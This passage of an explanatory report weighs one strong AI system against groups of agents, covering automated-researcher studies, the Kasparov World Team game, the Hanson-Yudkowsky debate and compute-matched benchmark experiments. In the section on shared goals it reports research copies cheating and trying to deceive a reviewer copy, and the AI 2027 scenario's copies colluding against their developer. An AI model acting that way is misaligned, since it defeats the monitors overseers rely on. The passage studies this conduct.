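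The revision makes the scenario's dates more plausible but provides little evidence about its picture of a collective, because AI could speed up research just as much by giving each human researcher a very good assistant.

### What deployed copies can share

Hinton's averaging takes place while developers train a model. They usually fix the weights before customers use it. Workday notes in its account of a talk with Hinton that the standard design also keeps the weights frozen while the model works through a sequence. Two copies can therefore solve the same hard problem for different customers, and no copy's weights will retain the solution. To pass it on, the copies have to write it in a message or file, or the developer has to include records of their work in later training.

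In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. The copies worked in parallel, posted their findings to a forum and uploaded their code for the others to use. A method scored 0 if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. The copies reached 0.97 in five days, while two of the human researchers had reached 0.23 after spending seven days tuning earlier methods. However, when the team tried one of the copies' best ideas on a production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

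Wen and colleagues found in preliminary tests that sharing worked best when every agent had all the findings as files in its own workspace. Agents with only a search tool tended to search by keyword, so they missed results they hadn't thought to look for. The researchers also suggest training future models on the complete logs, including the failures that scientists seldom publish. That would be a slower form of Hinton's shared learning, because the copies' experience would reach the weights of a later model.

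Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether copies of a model find better methods when they share results. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods that would correct a fault in a small model, such as sycophancy, the habit of giving in to a user's mistaken belief. In each round, a copy read its own notes and the results on a shared forum, proposed a method, trained the small model for about half an hour and posted its score and code. The best method closed 23.3% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score, compared with 17.1% in a test where the researchers removed the forum.

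The experiment leaves open whether sharing through the forum helped, because each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs of the same setup differed by more than these figures do. In the same experiment, copies that kept the forum and a prepared literature review but lost access to the internet closed 29.4%, about six points more than copies with everything. Losing the internet probably did not help them, so a difference of six points could easily be chance.

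Chen and colleagues also compared the copies' best methods with ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. The copies' methods did better on all seven faults for which the humans proposed ideas. But the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while each winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Neither study tested a single copy with the whole team's budget, so neither can show that five copies achieve more than one copy working five times as long.

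Parallel copies also tend to have the same ideas. In the sycophancy experiments, 98% of the proposed methods trained the small model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Wen and colleagues found that nine copies with different assigned directions made faster progress and finished higher than nine copies left to choose for themselves. Chen and colleagues could not reproduce this benefit on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into harmful answers. They gave each of five copies a different human idea to start from, but within about 20 attempts the team's methods were no more varied than those of teams that had started from one idea or none, and its final scores were no better. Chen and colleagues ran each arrangement seven times, while Wen and colleagues ran each only once, so the jailbreak result deserves more weight. If copies drift towards the same methods wherever they start,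 some of the additional copies are repeating work, and they are likely to miss the same problems.

### Whether copies share goals

Patel assumes that a firm of copies has no principal-agent problem, that is, no workers who pursue aims different from the company's. Copies do have the same dispositions, and they tend to act alike when given the same instructions and information, but in a company they have different jobs. Two copies told to maximise their own departments' budgets will compete for the same money because they respond to such orders in the same way.

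In Chen and colleagues' study, before a copy of Claude Opus 4.8 could train anything, another copy checked its code for forbidden shortcuts. The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In eight of these, the copy doing the research tried to mislead the reviewer by disguising a plan that broke the rules. Such deception was rare, and none of the eight attempts produced a top-three method. Still, these copies tried to deceive a reviewer with the same weights, because they had to raise a score and the reviewer had to enforce the rules.

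Copies might also agree too well. In *AI 2027*, the copies of Agent-4 share goals that OpenBrain never intended, and they cooperate smoothly against the company. Patel likewise expects the principal-agent problem to worsen between a firm's AI managers, who know everything about the business, and its human shareholders, who know very little. Shared goals could make a collective more capable, but they would also make the copies unreliable as checks on one another. To address this, the safety team in *AI 2027* asks a copy of Agent-3 to assess an experiment, erases the copy's memory, asks again in different words and looks for discrepancies, though a copy that gives the same false answer both times would pass.

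## The case that one strong system beats a group

If a model cannot solve a problem, a thousand copies of it may all fail in the same way. People who favour a single strong system therefore argue that improving the model helps more than adding agents. They also argue that messages between agents lose information, that one model can be trained to use a group's method, and that much of the reported advantage of groups comes from extra computation.

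### Ability and numbers

A group of chimpanzees can't do physics, however large it is. Bostrom's idea of a quality superintelligence rests on the same comparison, with humans in the chimpanzees' place. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky examines the comparison between chimpanzees and humans in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Evolution can change the size of an organ quickly, so if only size mattered, the path from our early ancestors to modern humans would probably have been much shorter. Yudkowsky infers that most of the difference lies in how the brain processes information. The mathematician John von Neumann also did far more science than an average person, though his brain was roughly ordinary in size.

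A simple formula shows when numbers can make up for ability. If each of N agents has an independent chance p of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of them solves it is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each agent has a one in a hundred chance of solving a problem, 300 agents have a 95% chance that at least one will solve it. If each agent's chance is one in a million, it takes about three million agents to reach 95%, and if it is zero, no number is enough. A better model that raises each agent's chance from one in a million to one in a hundred therefore helps as much as using 10,000 times as many agents. This calculation assumes that the agents work separately, but people developed physics by building on one another's work.

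Humans have reached the Moon and chimpanzees have not, but Yudkowsky points out that humans are also far more numerous and communicate far better, so the Moon landing does not measure the power of one human brain. The comparison suggests that a group's members need a certain level of ability, but not that an individual with that ability can do without the group.

The argument is also stronger for some tasks than for others. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, a page from Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, notes that Boeing designs far better aircraft than any one of its engineers could, because many people can work on the parts at once. But it argues that a company the size of Microsoft that took up the board game Go in 2010 could have done little more than pick its strongest player, and would have lost to the world champion. Robert Miles's video *Why not just think of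 AGI like a corporation* similarly claims that a team of fairly good players sharing one army in the strategy game StarCraft would lose to one very good player. These two cases are thought experiments, but both works also cite a real game of chess.

### Kasparov versus the World

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's highest-rated chess player, played a game over the internet against a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people. After each of his moves, four young players had 12 hours to publish recommendations. The public then had 18 hours to discuss the position on a forum and vote, and the team played whichever move got the most votes. About 5,000 people voted on a typical move. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

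Yudkowsky estimates that the World Team had about 10^18 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and lost to Kasparov, who had about 10^14. He attributes the loss partly to the players' reliance on speech to share their thinking. No player could analyse a position and then copy that state of mind into a hundred others, who would each explore a variation. Yet he also thinks the team played far better than its strongest individual players. If so, the World Team met the formal test of outperforming its best member and still lost to a stronger single system.

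The team's defeat is evidence about how a group decides whom to trust, as well as about whether numbers can replace ability. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old among the four advisers, collected the forum's suggestions and refutations into a single tree of analysis, and the team followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. Later computer analysis showed that the position after move 50 was a draw with best play. On move 54, the other three advisers recommended moves that would have kept the draw, but the voters followed Krush again, and her move lost.

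Kasparov also read the team's forum during the game, while the team could not see his analysis. Yudkowsky added in a footnote that this weakens the evidence "substantially". Kasparov sometimes consulted two other players as well.

A similar game in 2025 ended in a draw. TarjeiJS, a writer for Chess.com, reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that the world's top-ranked player drew with a crowd that had five coaches. They played Freestyle Chess, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start. On move five, the crowd's vote for a sound move won by only 700 votes over a move that would have lost a piece. Two games, one lost and one drawn, cannot establish how a large group of weaker players generally fares against a champion.

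### What messages leave out

Speech slowed down the World Team, and agents that communicate in text have a similar problem. Tran and Kiela express it in terms of information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that a single agent can see, and M the messages that agents write on the basis of C. The mutual information I(Y;C) measures how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, then gives

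I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M)

An agent that sees all the information in C could write the same messages itself and answer from them exactly as the receiving agent would. So if it makes the best possible use of C, it does at least as well as that agent. An agent given only a five-line summary of a contract cannot recover a clause that the summary left out.

Real models do not make the best possible use of their context. Tran and Kiela tested this weakness on questions that require four linked facts by replacing part of the context with random tokens. With 30% replaced, a single agent did better than a team that worked through the question in stages, but with 70% replaced the team was clearly better, perhaps because its separate stages filtered out some of the noise. When the researchers added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent did better at every amount tested.

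The theorem also doesn't account for the work of using information. The expression 17 × 23 determines the answer, 391, but somebody still has to do the multiplication. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proves that agents with identical prompts cannot gain information about the answer by talking to each other. It doesn't show whether a debate or an agent working alone makes better use of the same number of tokens.

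When agents start with different facts, a group can do much worse than a single agent that has all of them. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of a small Llama model a choice between four candidates. Every copy saw the same four facts, which favoured a wrong candidate, and two of six further facts, which favoured the right one. After debating, the copies chose correctly 18.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. A single copy that saw all the facts chose correctly 92.5% of the time. Sun and colleagues call this kind of loss the collaboration tax.

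Each copy had only two private facts to report and enough room in its messages to do so, but all five copies mentioned everything they knew in just 6% of the problems. Better training might teach agents to share facts the others lack, so the result is more evidence of a weakness in one small model than of a permanent limit on groups.

Tran and Kiela's error analysis also suggests that lost messages are only part of the problem. With the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent was right and the team wrong on 124 questions, while the team was right and the single agent wrong on 72. In 23 of the 124, the team wrote the correct answer in its reasoning but left it out of the final reply. In the other 101, the correct answer never appeared in the team's reasoning. Some of those failures may come from facts that an earlier message omitted, but Tran and Kiela also describe teams that considered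 too many possibilities and drifted from the question.

### Training a group's method into one model

Even where a group does better, its lead may not last. Developers often train one model to imitate another's output, a method called distillation, and they can also train a single model to imitate a group. In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a model debate each problem and revise their reasoning after reading one another's. They kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, especially where an agent corrected its own mistake, and trained a single, usually smaller, model on it. In the most reliable version, another model scored each step of the single model's reasoning, and reinforcement learning strengthened the reasoning that scored well.

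Across 120 experiments, distillation, which trains a single model to imitate a debating group, improved that model by an average of 4.8% and left it only slightly behind the group. Once trained, the model answers with the compute of one agent. This is good evidence that at least some of the benefit of debate does not require several agents when answering. The study of "societies of thought" inside reasoning models suggests that a model can learn something like debate without a group to imitate.

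The gains averaged 4–6% on the kind of problem used in training but only 1–3% on other kinds. They were smallest on medical questions, which depend heavily on factual knowledge. Increasing the debate from five agents to ten or twenty did not help a very small student model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and only modestly helped one with 8 billion.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the debate. On a set of school mathematics problems, Luo and colleagues compared their method with training a model on reasoning it had produced alone. Training on solitary reasoning raised the score by 0.99% and distilling the debate raised it by 1.62%, so the model could get more than half of the gain without a group. In the main experiments, the debaters were also larger than the students, so the students' gains may have come partly from learning from a better model rather than from a group.

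Some groups may be too complex for one agent to replace. Xiaoxiao Li argues in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) that developers can turn certain multi-agent systems into one agent with a library of skills. Beyond a certain size, the library becomes too large for the agent to manage, and the work has to be divided among a hierarchy of agents. If so, a single agent can eventually catch up with a group only when the group's methods fit within that agent's capacity.

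Distillation of this kind also requires the group to succeed first, since the single model can learn the method only after the group has used it. Luo and colleagues could pick out the successful debates because they already knew the correct answers. On an unsolved problem, a developer would need some other way to recognise success.

### Extra computation

As with Anthropic's research system, a debate's advantage over a single answer may come from extra computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi separates this effect from that of the discussion with an identity, in which f is the best accuracy that agents can reach on the group's budget without reading each other's work:

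group − single answer = (group − f) + (f − single answer)

A group's result can differ from a single agent's both because its members coordinate and because it uses more computation. In 14 comparisons from one published study, a single answer was correct 67.0% of the time on average, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a majority vote among the five agents' first answers, before any discussion, 74.7%. The debate beat the single answer by 4.5 percentage points, but the discussion used more computation than the vote and made the result about three points worse.

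Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine studies to check whether groups of agents still beat a single model when the model is sampled several times independently. Among the comparisons that included these samples, groups beat a single answer in 123. In 53 of those, the group no longer had an advantage when compared with the several samples. However, six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these figures do not show how often groups lose their advantage across the research literature.

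The audit is evidence against having agents confer, more than against using several of them. In the example above, five answers were better than one, as long as the agents did not discuss them. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classifies such votes as single-agent because no call to the model receives the output of another. Someone who considers five separate attempts a group could interpret the same result as a success for a very simple group.

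### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

If ability matters more than numbers, one AI project with a sufficiently better system might outperform everyone else combined. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this possibility in 2008 in blog posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for very rapid self-improvement by an AI.

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company, UberTool, that develops tools that help improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. The closest real case Hanson knew of was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build better tools for building tools. In 1968 his team gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never became radically productive, even at improving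 its own tools, and in the early 1970s it lost most of its funding and dispersed.

Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. Competitors copy leaked information, which is easier when they share technical standards. Firms that buy from one another also share in each other's success. Hanson argued that these forces had made farming and industry spread more evenly than some earlier breakthroughs, and he expected leaks to limit a leader's advantage in future too. This resembles Drexler's picture of many AI services that improve one another, with no single system in control.

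Yudkowsky agreed that such factors matter but put most weight on how quickly a competitor's output improves its own abilities. A computer mouse helps an engineer work without improving the engineer's brain, whereas an AI that rewrote its own program would improve the system that designs the next improvement. A comment from the debate, *How is this not a surface analogy?*, adds that even if AIs traded improvements with each other, people could not use them, because nobody can install a better algorithm in a human brain. This is a reason to expect humans to fall behind, but not to expect one AI to surpass a community of AIs that trade improvements.

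Engelbart's failure is fair evidence about tools that leave their users' minds unchanged, but weaker evidence about AI that improves itself. One strong system is more likely to beat a group if AI progress comes from a few large discoveries, which one project could keep secret, than if it comes from many small ones, which would be harder to find alone and to hide.

Yudkowsky and Hanson debated again in 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street. Yudkowsky argued that the first to benefit from an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the pioneers of farming and industry did of theirs, and Hanson argued against this. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson reports that the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson gave this result little weight, on the grounds that contrarians usually win such debates.

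In the 2013 work, Yudkowsky argued that humanity is a weaker competitor than its size suggests. Few people are scientists, each scientist spends years learning what others already know, and they can share ideas only through slow channels such as speech. One well-funded AI project might therefore be able to afford as much computing power as civilisation actually applies to a scientific problem. He still expected a single project to pull ahead, but he called Hanson's usual question, why humans lack an ability that someone attributes to AI, "clearly wise and correct".

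Yudkowsky also observed that science seems to gain much more from an extra decade than from extra scientists. One explanation is that discoveries have to build on each other in sequence, but in that case more hardware would not speed up an AI much either. He preferred to blame human institutions. A single AI running on more hardware might avoid their faults, but so might a well-organised group of AIs.

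### When the stronger model is copied

People who expect more from groups have a good reply to the argument from quality, which is that whoever builds a stronger model can run many copies of it and organise them into a better group. Yudkowsky himself writes that the World Team could have scaled more efficiently if its members had been able to copy chess skills from one another, as AIs can. Arbital likewise predicts that a superintelligence will run perfectly coordinated copies of itself as it gains computing power.

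In the earlier exam example, a model that scored 92 in both subjects beat a pair of specialists that scored 90. Two copies of the stronger model could also score 92 by having one copy answer every question. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out more generally that agents able to communicate may also choose not to. The best possible group therefore never does worse than the best single agent on the same budget.

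This holds for the best possible group, but real groups can fall well below their best member, as Pappu and colleagues' teams did. Organising copies may also help less as the model improves, since Kim and colleagues found that the gains from adding agents level off once a single agent can solve about 45% of the tasks. A group made from the strongest model is also better evidence for using copies than for a society of different agents.

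Copies of an AI that exchange messages are a multi-agent system, although supporters of a single system could accept the whole reply and call the copies one AI spread over more hardware. The practical choice is whether to divide a given amount of computation among several copies or give it all to one.

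## Whether a group still wins when one agent gets the same computing budget

To fairly compare one agent with several, researchers have to run the same model both ways, on the same tasks and with the same computing budget. Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT did this with nine models in a study released in December 2025 and published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. Depending on the task, using several agents instead of one raised the success rate by as much as 80.8% or cut it by as much as 70%.

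### Four kinds of team against one agent

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each supplied three of the models, ranging from the small GPT-5 nano to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, the agents work without seeing one another's output, and a final step joins their answers together.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator hands out parts of the task. The other agents report only to the orchestrator, which checks and combines their work over several rounds.
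- A decentralised team has no orchestrator. Every agent can message every other, and they debate in rounds until they reach a consensus.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets the other agents exchange a limited number of messages directly.

The researchers used six benchmarks, but Anthropic withdrew one of its models before they ran the last two, so the experiment covers 260 configurations instead of 270. Every configuration had the same prompts and tools, and the researchers matched computing budgets by the total number of passes through the agent loop.

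The table compares two kinds of team with a single agent, averaged over the models. The changes are relative to the single agent's success rate, so +80.8% on financial analysis means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Change with a centralised team | Change with an independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Command-line jobs (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
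| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Crafting in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |
| Office tasks (WorkBench) | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |

Decentralised teams did best on web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). Across all six benchmarks and four kinds of team, the average change was −0.3%. That average is little help in choosing a design, because individual results fall far above and below it.

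Unlike many simple groups, the independent teams were handicapped by a final step that put their answers side by side without comparing them or taking a vote. Their poor scores are therefore weak evidence against having several agents work separately and then vote, the method that beat debate in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's comparisons.

### Why crafting went badly and finance went well

In PlanCraft, an agent has to make objects in the video game Minecraft. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe (six blocks of diorite in two rows of three), moves the blocks onto the crafting grid and crafts the wall. Each step depends on the one before it, and the job takes three turns.

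A centralised team divided the same job among three agents. One researched the recipe, which can be looked up instantly, and another checked the inventory, which every agent could already see. The third crafted the wall, the only necessary step. The team used much of its computing budget on messages, although the task needed hardly any.

In financial analysis, a single agent searched for news of a merger, looked through company filings and then followed one lead after another, but did not search widely enough. A centralised team assigned regulation and news to one agent, filings to another and the effect on operations to a third. The three could work at the same time, and the orchestrator could combine their findings at the end.

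This explanation is plausible, but Kim and colleagues reached it by reading records of the runs after they had seen the contrast in scores. Their measure of task complexity, which accounts for how much later steps depend on earlier ones, barely differs between Finance-Agent (0.41) and PlanCraft (0.42). A stronger test would have people rate in advance how well each task divides into parts, then check whether the ratings predict which tasks gain from a team.

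### Whether the budgets were really equal

Kim and colleagues say they matched total reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per attempt. But they also report that a centralised team took 27.7 turns per task and a hybrid team 44.3, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. A single agent achieved about three times as many successes per thousand tokens as a centralised team, although their average success rates were almost the same. The centralised team must therefore have used about three times as many tokens in that calculation, perhaps because the matched budget left out messages between agents.

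If the teams did have more computation, their losses on crafting are even stronger evidence against using a team for such tasks, but their gains on financial analysis are harder to interpret because some of the improvement may have come from the extra tokens.

Larger teams also spend more on coordination. A curve fitted to the results predicts about 69 turns for a team of six and 157 for a team of ten. Kim and colleagues conclude that, on a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for reasoning once a team has more than three or four agents. But in a separate test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best in a team of seven, so the limit probably varies by model.

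### The threshold near 45%

A team has less room to improve on an agent that already succeeds most of the time, but it still has to pay for coordination. Kim and colleagues estimated where the cost begins to exceed the benefit by fitting a statistical model to all 260 configurations. In that model, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The expression is zero when P is 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45%. Above that rate, the model predicts that more agents will make the result worse.

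The threshold's location is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the second number is exactly right, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

The study also uses only six benchmarks. Different models get similar results on the same benchmark, so the 260 configurations provide much less evidence about kinds of task than 260 unrelated experiments would. When Kim and colleagues allow for this, the term that makes extra agents less useful at high success rates is no longer statistically significant. Teams' tendency to succeed on the tasks where a single agent succeeds is still significant, but it would exist even if teams helped equally at every level of difficulty. Kim and colleagues still call the levelling-off their most robust finding.

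On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help for 15 of the 16 model-benchmark pairings (94%). The journal version, Kim, Gu and colleagues' *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), presents the threshold as a practical rule for choosing a design, not as a universal principle.

In the table, such a rule identifies some tasks where a team doesn't help, but it can't show which of the others will benefit. On the three benchmarks where a single agent scored above 45%, neither kind of team in the table improved on it. On the other three, a single agent scored between 31% and 35%, but the effect of a centralised team ranged from a 19% loss to an 81% gain. A low success rate leaves room for improvement, but a team can provide it only if the work divides well.

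A better model will push many tasks above the threshold, and one agent may then do better than a team on those tasks. But people also give better models harder work, on which a single agent again fails most of the time. The threshold therefore does not imply that teams will gradually become useless.

### Seventeen times the errors, or 18% more

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. These figures are estimates of the extra work that arises when coordination between agents fails, not counts of wrong answers. They come from an analysis of the tokens in the agents' working records.

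The study measures wrong answers by dividing the team's failure rate by the single agent's. Based on the study's average success rates, an independent team fails 63.0% of the time and a single agent 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. The ratio for a centralised team is 1.01. A ratio of 17 would be impossible at these rates, because even a team that failed every task would fail less than twice as often as a single agent.

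Centralised teams do better than independent ones on both measures, probably because an orchestrator can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer. But the larger figures did not help the statistical model predict success once it accounted for other features of the teams. Most of the extra work in the records does not lead to additional wrong answers.

### How far the experiment can be generalised

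The statistical model has an R² of 0.373 on configurations not used to fit it, so it explains about 37% of the variation in their success rates. A simpler version that used only the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360, so the detailed measurements of messages, overhead and errors added very little. The full model is better at ranking designs than at predicting scores. It picked the best of the five arrangements in 87% of the held-back cases, compared with 20% for a random choice.

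The researchers used only 20 tasks each from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, so a single result has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. For any one model, the differences of a few per cent in software repair could therefore be due to chance. They also gave all the models the same prompts, without adapting the prompts to each kind of team.

Most of the teams consisted of copies of one model, so the experiment does little to test whether variety makes a society of agents stronger. The researchers did try 13 mixed teams on web research. Centralised mixed teams scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams using only the stronger model, while decentralised mixed teams scored 2 points higher. With Anthropic's models, however, a weak orchestrator with strong subagents succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 32% for a team of strong models. For all three companies'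 models, strong subagents mattered more than a strong orchestrator. The agents in these mixed teams differed mainly in strength rather than in what they knew.

All nine models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may coordinate better but may also need less help, so it is hard to guess which way the results would move.

### Other comparisons at equal budgets

Anthropic's research system (June 2025) gained 90.2% but used nearly four times as many tokens. Kim and colleagues' centralised teams had the same basic design, an orchestrator with subagents, but gained only 0.2% over a single agent on web research. This suggests that the design alone cannot account for Anthropic's gain. It does not show that the gain came entirely from extra tokens, because the models, tools and questions also differed.

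Tran and Kiela compared single agents with teams on questions that require linking facts, using models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama and Gemini 2.5 families. With the same number of reasoning tokens, single agents did as well as the teams or better.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reports 18 comparisons on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench in which teams and single agents had the same number of passes through the loop. The teams scored an average of 4.2 percentage points lower (1.7 points lower on SWE-bench Verified and 6.7 on Terminal-Bench). Each comparison used only 20 tasks, so the average is more reliable than any single result.

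The same audit contains one exception in favour of groups. With roughly equal computation, debate scored 1.3 points higher than a majority vote among separate answers from one model, and a mixture of agents, in which models build on one another's answers, scored 2.7 points higher than the vote. These gains could matter to a company that answers millions of questions, but they are much smaller than supporters of groups often expect.

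The choice of single-agent baseline also changes the result. In data from Jwalapuram and colleagues, which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined, groups beat a single answer in 42% of comparisons but beat several answers from the same model in only 25%. The 25% figure is somewhat unfair to groups, because the published single-model scores were the best observed across the entries.

Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that one model does better at programming than two agents sharing the work. Diyi Yang, the senior author of the research, says the best coding agents "lose nearly half their capability when paired up to share work". She attributes the loss to poor social skills, since the agents write well but do not use language to coordinate. Kim and colleagues' teams lost much less on software repair, between 2% and 15%. This may be partly because a team repairing one fault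 has less to keep consistent than two agents that each change part of a shared program.

Some of the difficulty of working together also comes from using tools built for people. Cursor, a company that makes AI coding software, found that the usual programs for tracking changes to code cannot keep up with hundreds of agents, because they make one user wait while another finishes. With an ordinary tracking program, a group of Cursor's agents saved about 1,000 changes an hour at its peak. After Cursor built its own system, the peak rose to about 1,000 a second. Better tools can evidently remove some of the difficulty, but a group that saves more changes has not necessarily written a better program than one agent could have written for the same money.

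### What a team gains in time

A company with a deadline may prefer a team even if one agent would do the job with fewer tokens. Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the most time that a team can save. If a share p of the work can run in parallel and N agents divide that share equally, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

Suppose a job takes one agent 100 hours, and 80 of those hours are work that others could share. Ten agents finish the shared part in 8 hours, so the whole job takes 28 hours. A thousand agents finish the shared part in about five minutes, but the other 20 hours remain. The job is then done 4.98 times as fast as with one agent, and adding more agents can never make it five times as fast.

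The useful number of agents therefore depends mostly on how much of the work can't be divided among them. If that share fell from 20% to 1%, a thousand agents would finish 91 times as fast as one agent. A better way of dividing the job can save more time than hundreds of extra agents. The law also assumes that coordination takes no time, so it overestimates how much faster a real team would be.

The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that a team of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance, according to Clark's *Import AI 475* (2026), a newsletter about AI research. Each of the four used about half as many tokens as the single agent, so working in parallel, they could finish in about half the time.

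Ord expresses this as a power law in which N agents are worth N^λ times as much as one agent, when every agent gets the same number of tokens. Ten agents are worth three to five times as much as one, which puts λ between about 0.5 and 0.7. A hundred agents would be worth 9 to 25 times as much as one.

By the same formula, ten agents that split one agent's computing budget equally would together achieve what a single agent would achieve with 30–50% of that budget. On Ord's figures, then, a team finishes sooner than a single agent but needs more compute to do the same work.

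Naam reaches a similar conclusion in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026). Adding agents helps a group solve many problems faster, but it does much less to help the group solve harder problems, and this gain may stop altogether. Naam acknowledges that he has fewer experiments to go on than he would like.

Neither argument rules out a team beating a single agent that has the same computing budget. Ord compares a team with a single agent that receives ten times as many tokens as each team member and uses them well. But a real agent may fill its context window or keep pursuing a bad idea, so its extra tokens achieve little. On a long enough task, ten agents with fresh context windows could do better, even though they waste some effort.

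### Covering ground and finding the best result

A team of ten agents can be very good at trying many options and still be slow to find the best one. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) separates these two aims using simulations of agents exploring an unfamiliar problem.

Each simulated task is a network of steps, typically about 723 in 17 layers. An agent can start a step only after finishing all the steps it depends on. The simulation imitates a search for a good recipe for training an AI model, so each new step is a variation on an earlier recipe and has its own value. Early variations are usually improvements. In the deepest layer, only about one in three is, and each step takes ten times as long as one at the start.

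Chai scores every run on coverage, which is the share of steps the agents have finished, and on best score, which is the highest value among the finished steps. In the standard team, a coordinator starts another agent on an available step whenever an agent has nothing left it can do.

More agents can raise coverage quickly, because many steps become available at once and do not depend on one another. Coverage matters to a security team that must check every part of a program for flaws, or a lawyer who must read every document in a case.

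The best score depends much more on depth. In simulated tasks of the typical size, the best recipe lies on average 94% of the way down. By Chai's figures for how long each step takes, a chain through all 17 layers takes about 93 times as long as the first step alone. Adding agents does not shorten this time, because each step has to wait for the one before it. Extra agents can still help by exploring side branches, one of which may be the better route.

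Separate attempts at the same task can also differ in how promising they are. In the simulations, about one network in six contains a recipe worth at least 95% of a very good result. If four agents each fully explored a separate network, the chance that at least one network contained such a recipe would be 1 − (5/6)^4, or about 52%. But if they split one agent's budget, they may not reach the deep layers where the good recipes usually are. With a small budget, it may be better to make one thorough attempt, while a large budget can be enough for several.

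Chai fitted the shape of the simulated networks to only two real searches, one for a way to train a language model and one for an image generator. Problems in other fields may have much shorter chains, or a single difficult step that more exploration would not make easier.

### The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. It also gives a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

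OpenAI ran an internal model as a very large group of agents to work on a math problem. *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* (Conover, 2026) reports that thousands of agents took part, and TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) gives the figures as 10,000 agents and 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, they worked 880,000 hours in total, which would take a single agent about 100 years. No company would wait that long, so the group's speed made a practical difference, however efficiently it used its computing budget.

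The proof is good evidence that a very large group of agents can solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for about 90 years. It does not show how much the agents gained from working together. One agent might have found the decisive idea by itself, in which case the other 9,999 would mainly have raised the chance that at least one agent found it. A hundred agents working for longer might also have succeeded, and so might 10,000 agents that did not communicate.

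The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was proved in November in a different way. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found the proof while working with the company's model Claude. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), Alpöge began with an easier version of the setting and then steered the work towards another in which a pair of ideas could perhaps be combined. Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

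This looks more like a partnership between a person and a model than a large society of agents. But the finished proof has about 17 million lines of Lean code, far more than fits in a model's context window. Claude would have had to write code on that scale in many separate runs, either one after another or in parallel. The main idea of a proof can therefore come from one mathematician and one model, even if writing it out in full takes a great deal of work that is easy to divide.

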